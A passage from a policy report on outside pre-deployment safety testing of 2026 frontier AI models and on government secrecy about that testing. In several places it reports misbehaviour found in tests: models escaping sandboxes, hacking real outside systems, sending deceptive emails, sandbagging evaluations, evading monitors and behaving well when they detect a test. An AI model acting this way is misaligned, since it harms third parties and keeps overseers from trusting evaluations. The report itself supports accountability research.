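Microsoft has no row because its announcement in May described a programme of joint work rather than a test of a particular release. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, so some tests of the products it sells appear under OpenAI's name.

The column for testing time has the most missing entries. Companies are fairly willing to name a respected tester because it reflects well on them, but disclosing how long the test lasted can make the same announcement look worse.

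### One tester and three Claude models

UK AISI's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show that one test does little to guarantee another. Anthropic sells its most capable models in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards on hacking and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to approved organisations. The two share an underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

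The institute was allowed to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected US organisations, but it did not get the next version, Mythos 5.1. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* asked why, and nobody has given a full public answer. One possible reason is the White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers. Another is that Anthropic had paused some external hacking tests after an incident involving the institute's own testing.

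Government testers have rarely confirmed in public that they did not have a particular model. The institute did so for Mythos 5.1 in a September letter, which The Tribune quoted. Without the letter, outsiders could easily have assumed that the institute had tested Mythos 5.1, as it had Mythos 5.

Other outsiders did test version 5.1. Anthropic names METR as one of them in the system card, dated 1 September. It also reports that an unnamed partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this as low severity. In the company's own simulations, the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for the previous version. UK AISI could not check the new figure before the model's release.

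UK AISI was again among the testers by November. It tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR and Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is the strongest entry in the table because the three testers are named, the timing is clear, and the system card has sections on METR's and UK AISI's work.

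Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's results therefore probably overstate what the released model can do in that area, whereas the usual worry is that a model gains abilities after testing. The results don't show whether other abilities changed too.

In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and the company says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. Both could be true if the old filters blocked many harmless requests. But testing the underlying model doesn't test its filters, which are the main difference between the public version and the version for approved users. Saying that three outsiders tested Fable 5.2 would therefore overstate the evidence.

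### A fix that the tester could not check

The clearest limit on a tester's access in 2026 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in the safeguards that stop people from using the model for hacking. It also said its campaigns with external red-teamers confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak of this kind. But UK AISI could not properly run the tests needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

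OpenAI had outsiders attack the launch version, so Transformer, a publication about AI policy, slightly overstated the case when it concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. But OpenAI organised that work and reported the result, and a filter that blocks all the verified jailbreaks may still miss one that nobody has tried. UK AISI was well placed to look for new jailbreaks, but without a proper test of the final version it could not say whether the fix had worked.

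People know about the gap in GPT-5.5's testing because somebody disclosed it. A company whose testers had the same difficulty but said nothing would have a cleaner record, so the gap does not show that OpenAI gives testers worse access than its rivals do.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the main outside testers on record are UK AISI and Apollo Research. UK AISI found that the model sometimes took actions beyond its task, including simulated attacks on the software supply chain, even when its instructions explicitly set the task's limits. This happened in a minority of cases, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Apollo found that the model falsified data much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

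Apollo apparently had very little time for testing. MindStudio, a software vendor, reported on its blog that Apollo had roughly three days, but a vendor's blog is too weak a source to hold Apollo or OpenAI to that figure. If the figure is right, Apollo had less than half the time that UK AISI once set aside for its lightest tier of testing.

Three days would be a particular problem with Astra. Futurum Group also reports that the model can deliberately underperform in evaluations and evade monitors built to catch this. Testers need time to tell whether a model can't do a task or is deliberately underperforming. The misbehaviour that outside testers found is still good evidence, but the reassuring results, such as Apollo's on falsified data, deserve less weight.

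OpenAI is fairly open about the limits of its testing. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### When a release comes in stages

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts on 30 September 2026. Google said it was voluntarily giving the US government access before the model's wide release and would also gather testers' feedback before then, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. June's executive order envisages the government getting a model before vetted experts do, but it isn't clear whether that happened here.

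It is equally unclear when the British testing began. On 12 October, twelve days after the experts got the model, the UK's AI minister said that UK AISI's scientists were "now conducting" evaluations of it. That could mean they had started in September and were still working, which would count as pre-deployment testing, or that they had only just started, which would be too late.

Google now writes at length about its testing. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomes the safety report's 217 pages but often found scores in it that he had no way to interpret. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows four sections titled "Independent External Safety Testing": a general one, and one each on hacking, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Each is about a page long, so together they make up roughly 2% of the report. The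 part that tests whether the model's abilities could lead to a loss of control has no section with that title, although outsiders may have contributed to it under another heading.

Grok 4.8 shows that it can be unclear when a model has been released. On 10 November Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX bought xAI in February, said that the model was still in training and that a "soft rollout" to some users would begin that week. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that he gave no date for a general release. At the end of the month the model was reportedly still in beta testing, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026). If those users did get the model in November, xAI could accurately describe an outside test in December, before the official launch, as testing before release, even though people had already used the model.

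The latest Grok on general release is 4.7. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) covered its launch on 21 September. xAI had signed its agreement with CAISI four months earlier, so Grok 4.7 would be a good case for checking what the agreement changed. But upgraded safeguards are not evidence that CAISI or anyone else outside the company tested them.

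### Meta's report to follow

Meta's record is better for its first model of 2026 than for its latest. It gave Apollo Research a near-launch version of Muse Spark, released in April, and reported the unflattering result that the model recognised it was being tested more often than any other Apollo had seen. Muse Spark often identified scenarios as traps and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. Meta also included a section on third-party red-teaming in the safety report.

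In October Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models. The safety section of Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) mentions no outside tester and says a full report with more safety evaluations "will be available soon". Developers could use Muse Wonder the same day (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

Unlike Google in 2025, Meta published a model card at launch. The card covers hacking, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reached its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Meta judged the remaining risk with safeguards in place to be moderate or lower.

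The case for releasing Muse Wonder therefore depends heavily on its safeguards. An outsider's attempt to break them would be more useful to the public than almost any other test of the model, especially before developers start using it. A later report can reveal that such a test took place, but it would come too late for anyone who had to decide in October whether to trust the model.

### What the list cannot show

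The table gives a rough idea of coverage. Of its 12 releases, seven appear to have had some outside testing before release, although for two of them this is an inference from the date of the system card. The other five are uncertain. Coverage for these models is therefore somewhere between

**7 ÷ 12 ≈ 58%** and **12 ÷ 12 = 100%**

and even this range depends on what belongs in the list. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. If they are added and nobody outside tested them, the minimum falls to 7 out of 14, or 50%.

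Which models are covered depends on the promise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, which was already on sale. The White House wording of September 2023 would therefore exclude it. Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as comparable to Fable 5.1 on most workloads, so the White House wording would exclude that model too, but Seoul's would arguably include it.

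Secret tests are the main reason the upper limit stays at 100%. In October, the British minister announced that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models" but named only Gemini 4 Argon, and the announcement did not identify all the others, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted. Any model with a dash in its row could have had such a test.

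Some tests become public because they go wrong, and might otherwise have attracted no attention. In August 2026 an outside firm called Irregular was running hacking tests on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 when a mistake in the set-up let the model reach the internet and break into another company's systems. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records the incident.

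Most of what is known about the tests that did become public comes from the companies. They choose which of a tester's findings to summarise, and their wording doesn't always make clear whether a tester came from outside. OpenAI, for example, says GPT-6 Astra responds better to difficult requests drawn partly from "adversarial human red-teaming", which could mean staff, contractors or independent experts. Companies also revise their documents. Anthropic, to its credit, corrected the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after finding that it had described a change in grading that did not apply to the published scores. An outsider could hardly have found the error without access to the runs.

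Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a Norwegian project that compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. The project aimed to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, and it did not evaluate the models themselves. A systematic study like this can identify claims that nobody could check, but it can't establish whether they are true.

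A tester's name in the table is also weak evidence of a thorough test. Apollo would be listed for GPT-6 Astra whether it had three days or three months. Even a long test may reveal less than it used to, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and a model that notices a test can behave well for that reason. Apollo saw such suspicion in Muse Spark, Anthropic reports more of it in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in any other recent Claude model, and Mowshowitz notes a sharp rise in Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how its models will behave in real use.

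## What government testers disclose about their work

CAISI and UK AISI could fill many of the gaps in the record of releases, because they know which models they received and when. Each has published detailed results for some models, but neither appears to have published a full list of the models it has tested.

### More than 40 evaluations

In May 2026, when NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some on state-of-the-art models "that remain unreleased". This seems to be the only public count of CAISI's tests. It is unclear how many were pre-deployment tests, because NIST had just mentioned tests before release, tests after release and "other research".

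The statement is good evidence that CAISI got some models before the public did. It also suggests a steady pace of about two evaluations a month, if CAISI started when it signed its first agreements in August 2024. But NIST did not name the models or disclose when access began, what CAISI found, or how many models the agreements covered.

Without those facts, the number fits almost any level of coverage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the companies with agreements released 30 in-scope models over the period. If CAISI spent 10 of its 40 evaluations on models that never came out and the other 30 on 30 different in-scope models before launch, coverage would be 100%. Now suppose that 15 evaluations were of models already on sale, 10 were of models that never came out, and the remaining 15 were repeated tests of just eight models before launch. Coverage would be

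**8 ÷ 30 ≈ 27%**

and NIST could have published exactly the same sentence.

Other documents identify a few of the tests. CAISI and UK AISI published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and CAISI was one of the outside testers of GPT-5. In July 2026 Google said it had made the model 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the government before release (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). "The government" could mean CAISI, the NSA or both.

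CAISI soon took down even the announcement that mentioned the 40 evaluations. White House officials had told it to do so while they finished the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article from June carried by Hindustan Times.

### The halt in publishing

The same article reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models in private. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for testing to give more weight to security. Some of their colleagues were unhappy because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role.

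CAISI published at least two assessments after the June instruction, both of Chinese models. The Associated Press's November report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research is therefore a little too broad. The full text of that report is available in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages. CAISI finished it about three weeks after the model's release and published it nine days later. It judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models.

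The other, which CAISI (2026) and UK AISI released on 23 July, was a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven.

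The testers ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. So CAISI has, or at least shares, the kind of results outsiders would like to see for these models. The text of the assessment gives the results only as averages and ranges, without naming the models. It also doesn't show whether anyone ran these tests before the models came out.

CAISI also still publishes guidance. In early December, NIST's news list included a draft guide to uplift studies, open for comment until 22 February 2027, and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The halt apparently affects mainly reports on individual American models, which an outsider would need in order to check the companies' promises.

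At least one senator had asked about the halt before August, the month AP gave for Congress's questions. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 30 June, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and argued that open findings help researchers and companies across the industry.

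Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote the August letter. Khanna (2026) asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify the removal of CAISI's web page and the block on its reports. He wanted an answer by 1 September. Most of the letter concerned Chinese models, particularly reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on their propaganda and censorship.

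In their letters, Budd and Khanna pressed the administration to have CAISI publish more research, but neither asked which American models CAISI had tested before release. Even if the administration had agreed, the public would not have learned much about voluntary testing in the US.

### CAISI's money, leaders and bosses

AP put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at about $15 million for 2026, and reported that UK AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Transformer's figure is higher because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund to the same $10 million from Congress. The two accounts are consistent, since both ratios imply a UK AISI budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

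A small organisation may reasonably prefer running tests to writing 21-page reports. That could explain why it publishes few findings, but not why it publishes no list of models and dates, which would take almost no effort to produce.

CAISI has also had three leaders since April. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November CAISI still had no permanent leader.

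It is also unclear whom CAISI answers to. Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters, citing an October report by The Information, said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier, and that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to them.

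Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing, so giving him more control over it gives little reason to expect new reports.

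Company documents don't provide the missing information. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered but none that CAISI had. Yet CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model in June. It may have found nothing new, or it may have found things that the government didn't want Anthropic to describe. A reader of the card couldn't tell whether either of these had happened or CAISI had never had the model.

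### The unpublished framework

CAISI's silence partly reflects its choices about whether to publish individual reports. The government has also kept private the rules of the August framework for reviewing covered frontier models.

An unnamed White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was finished. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details, and the White House declined to comment. Forlini could not establish whether the reason for withholding it was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism or something else.

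Officials went through the framework with companies at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended. Forlini's sources said some smaller companies also attended, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

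Smaller developers and those that release open models complained that if customers come to see government review as a mark of approval, they may prefer closed models from companies that know how to get it. Some developers of open models didn't know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did, which made it harder for them to volunteer.

In September, more than two dozen groups made a similar argument in the coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They acknowledged that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and "operational details".

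On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of those taking part and the legal basis for the scheme. It sued on 1 September. By then only the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Cairncross runs, had addressed the substance of the request, saying only that it would need more than 20 days.

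Protect Democracy argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that it was not asking for secrets. It pointed out that the June order classifies only the benchmarking used to decide which models are covered and does not call for a classified framework.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still refused to release key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. The details are in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but it was summarising a government letter and index that Protect Democracy had put online. On 30 October ONCD, writing for all four agencies, withheld every one of the 60 pages they had found:

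- **The framework.** Seven pages, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July.
- **A draft executive order.** Seven pages from 24 May, which the government identified as its record of the scheme's legal authority.
- **Messages to AI companies.** 28 records, 46 pages in all, telling companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to get a covered model before release. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

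Among its legal grounds, the government said that releasing the framework could gravely damage national security, and that the lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. It also cited protections for the president's communications and legal advice, and a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information.

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The exemption the government cited applies only to properly classified information, and the official had described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified all or part of it later, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question as of 6 November.

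The index shows that officials were clearing partners to receive at least one covered model by 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework. It does not show how many models the 28 messages concern or whether any government scientist tested those models.

### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI publishes more about American models and names them. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the model as a "step up" from earlier ones and reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Anyone could compare these findings with Anthropic's reasons for withholding the model from the public.

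The institute has also published results that embarrassed itself and the companies. In August it disclosed that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests in July. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. It admitted it did not fully understand why they had moved on to real targets.

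That disclosure names the models, describes the set-up and gives the month of testing, which is more than CAISI has published about nearly any American model. It doesn't show when the institute first got access to either of the models it tested.

UK AISI also reports on trends across models, and sometimes explains how it chose the models. In July it published results for two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It chose them because each was a candidate for the best open model at hacking when it came out, and it planned to add Kimi K3 once Moonshot released the weights. It also drew on internal tests from 2025. The institute did not disclose in the report how many other models it had tested and left out.

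There seems to be no comparable rule for which tests of unreleased American models the institute discloses. For most of these models, its silence could mean that it ran no test or ran one privately.

Outsiders have also done little to check the institute's work. In November, the business committee criticized the institute's lack of powers, but no auditor appears to have published a review of how good its tests are or how often companies take its advice.

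### Who tests first

Politico, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to make UK AISI wait for new models. Neither government seems to have published the request.

Other evidence makes the report believable. The Cabinet Office credited the US government when testing resumed in October, which suggests Washington had played a part in the interruption. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests after the institute's July incident, which might explain why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1, but not why the White House would have approached OpenAI.

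The request may also have been an application of the June order. Protect Democracy reads the order as giving the US government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model before the developer can give it to any other entity, which would mean a British test had to wait for the American one to end. The order's wording is slightly narrower, because it puts the government ahead of other "trusted partners". Axios asked whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, but the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond. The answer may be in the seven pages the White House has withheld.

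UK AISI could still test some models if it went second. It tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that same month, so the request did not shut the institute out of every new model. But if a company plans to launch a model in 35 days and the Americans use their full 30, the British would have five days, less than they once set aside for their lightest tier of tests. If the company then launched a week early, the British would have no time to test, and the company could still truthfully announce that a government had tested its model.

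The dispute seems to be about American models in particular. The two institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July and updated it in August, weeks before the reported request.

### What secrecy protects

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this work secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but acknowledges the case for classifying the benchmark, since adversaries could otherwise work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Publishing a jailbreak before the company has fixed it would be reckless, and publishing test questions would spoil the tests.

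Companies also have secrets worth protecting. Revealing the name or launch date of an unreleased model can tip off competitors. Publishing the list of trusted partners would show hackers which organisations hold a model that is unusually good at hacking.

The best argument for secrecy may be that testing is voluntary. A company that expects a humiliating report might send CAISI a weaker version of its next model, or no model at all, and CAISI could do little about it. The government might learn more by keeping its findings private if companies then gave it full access.

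The British experience is some evidence against this. UK AISI published unflattering results about Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April, and Anthropic still gave it access to Mythos 5. The institute then lost access to Mythos 5.1, but the reported reasons were pressure from Washington and the July incident, rather than anger at its reports. One company's behaviour over a few months doesn't prove that companies would tolerate much more publicity.

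Most of the information an outsider needs to check a promise is not very sensitive. The table groups the facts by how much harm publishing them would do. These are estimates, since neither government has explained its reasons for publishing or withholding each fact.

| Fact | Risk to security | Cost to the company | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models tested before release | Very low | Very low | Every few months |
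| Names of released models that testers received | Low | Low | At launch |
| Dates on which access began and ended | Low | Low, once the model is out | At launch |
| Version tested, and whether safeguards were on | Low | Low | At launch |
| Whether testers finished their planned tests | Low | Some embarrassment | Soon after launch |
| Summary of findings | Moderate | Moderate | After the company has fixed any flaws |
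| The framework's procedures | Low, if thresholds stay secret | Low | Now |
| Names of trusted partners | Moderate to high | High | Perhaps never; a count would help |
| Names of unreleased models | Low to moderate | High | After release, if there is one |
| Working jailbreaks and secret test questions | High | High | Not while they still work |

The institutes have already published several of these facts without obvious harm. Their joint 2024 reports, for example, included the models' names, the timing of the tests and the scores. CAISI's July reports contain far more detail about Chinese models than anyone would need to check an American company's promise. The comparison has limits, because anyone could soon download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and their developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, had no agreement with CAISI that publication could endanger. But a name and two dates would reveal much less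 than those reports did.

Officials can also publish part of a document and classify the rest. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that on 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration for an "unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary", explaining how it limits access to advanced models. The same approach would suit the framework. The government could publish how a developer applies, how long a review lasts and who may see the model, and keep the threshold for hacking ability in a classified annex. The order does not require this. Hickok notes that it does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress, or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

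A short public register would help more than the framework's text in checking whether companies keep their promises. Each entry could list a released model's name, the version tested, and the dates testers got access and reported back. It would have shown whether CAISI tested Grok 4.7 before its September launch, and whether the British test of Gemini 4 Argon started before Google gave the model to outside experts.

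Some companies would probably dislike the register because people would notice which models were missing, and while testing stays voluntary, a few might be less willing to sign up. But the register would not expose trade secrets or jailbreaks. A company would lose only the ability to leave people unsure whether it had kept its word.

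## What happened after the tests

Testing matters most when it changes what someone does, whether that means making a small repair to a filter or withholding a model from millions of people. Companies have described a fair number of repairs. The big release decisions of 2026 are much better known but harder to connect to anything a government tester found.

### Repairs

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the more precise. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to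 others by changing how it enforces its rules or by retraining its classifiers, the automated systems that detect harmful requests and answers. It did not disclose how many of these reports led to a fix, or how long those fixes took.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five kinds of weakness as examples but does not give the total number of weaknesses or how long repairs took. Anthropic patched one kind, redesigned its safeguards because of another, and was still working on the most recent kind when it published.

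The table adds the best-documented repair of 2026. A dash means that the company gave no figure.

| Who found the problem | Where | How many | Time to repair | Found before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | 2 flaws | One business day or less | Apparently not |
| UK AISI | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than 12 reports | – | Testing ran before and after two launches |
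| CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks | 5 kinds, as examples | – | Some before, some after |
| Amazon researchers | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 1 technique | 18 days at most | No |

The fastest repair seems to have come from testing after release. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand how the system worked, but CAISI attacked the released version. A review limited to pre-deployment tests would leave out the only case with a clear count and repair time.

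UK AISI's work with OpenAI is better evidence for testing before release. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again, with meetings about once a week. This closely matches the cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that evaluators recommend. By the end, according to OpenAI's summary of the institute's view, beating the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account.

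Both governments have endorsed these accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* directs readers to the companies' posts, and NIST credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" at both companies. The companies therefore very probably did not invent the repairs. But neither government gives its own count, so outsiders cannot tell how many findings the companies rejected or left unfixed.

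It is also hard to know how much harm the repairs prevented. UK AISI could see how OpenAI's monitoring systems reasoned, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have neither advantage and would have struggled to find some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, which might have found some of these weaknesses anyway. Still, the repairs are good evidence that voluntary testing changed widely used products. Anthropic describes the testing as part of its agreements with the two institutes.

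There is less evidence for 2026. System cards that year listed more vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, but the institute could not properly test OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5. The best-documented repair, to Fable 5, began with a report from another company.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it decided, "based on these findings", to give the model only to a small number of partners for defensive work. It announced the decision on 7 April.

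Anthropic decided to restrict the model's release because of a result from its own tests. It also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, and used their results in its overall risk assessment, but it doesn't attribute the restriction to those results.

In results UK AISI published soon afterwards, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the developer and blogger Willison (2026) saw the report as independent support for Anthropic's claims. It does support them, although the institute warned that its simulated networks had no defenders and were easier targets than many real ones. The institute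 did not say in the report whether Anthropic should have released the model.

No promise required Anthropic to hold the model back, and the company noted in the system card that its safety policy did not either. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks but had a very different launch. If they are right about the scores, the tests alone did not determine what either company did.

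### The government forces Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

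At 5:21pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using both models, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched them off for everyone. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

The order relied on export law. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explained that it was a private "is-informed" letter to one company. Under the rules on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can require a licence, as sending it abroad would. McGuire said the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from those rules because of the effect on American businesses.

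A report by Amazon researchers apparently prompted the order. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told White House officials about the findings, according to Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*.

An outside finding probably caused the withdrawal, but it came from a company, after the release. The government's own testing had not stopped the launch three days earlier. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight other models it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimizing the finding, though it did name the models.

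Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the old safeguards and their replacements and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had led the department to act.

The withdrawal may also have had another reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official, from Axios' reporting, who said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. If so, the jailbreak may have mattered less than the government's sense that it was unprepared for any model this good at hacking.

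On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's account of the return gives no score or threshold that the new safeguards had to reach.

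Anthropic also made four new commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** Government partners can test a new model and its safeguards before broad release if the model "materially" advances abilities relevant to national security.
- **Information about jailbreaks.** Anthropic notifies the government of significant jailbreaks and shares the new safeguards so that others can test them.
- **Resources.** It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
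- **A common standard.** It works with the government and other companies on voluntary standards for security and testing.

The commitment to let others test new safeguards improves on the earlier promises because it would let testers check whether a fix works. But Anthropic still appears to decide which models qualify, and it set no minimum time for testing. It also made these promises just after its most capable public model had spent almost three weeks offline, so they are not good evidence of what companies promise without outside pressure.

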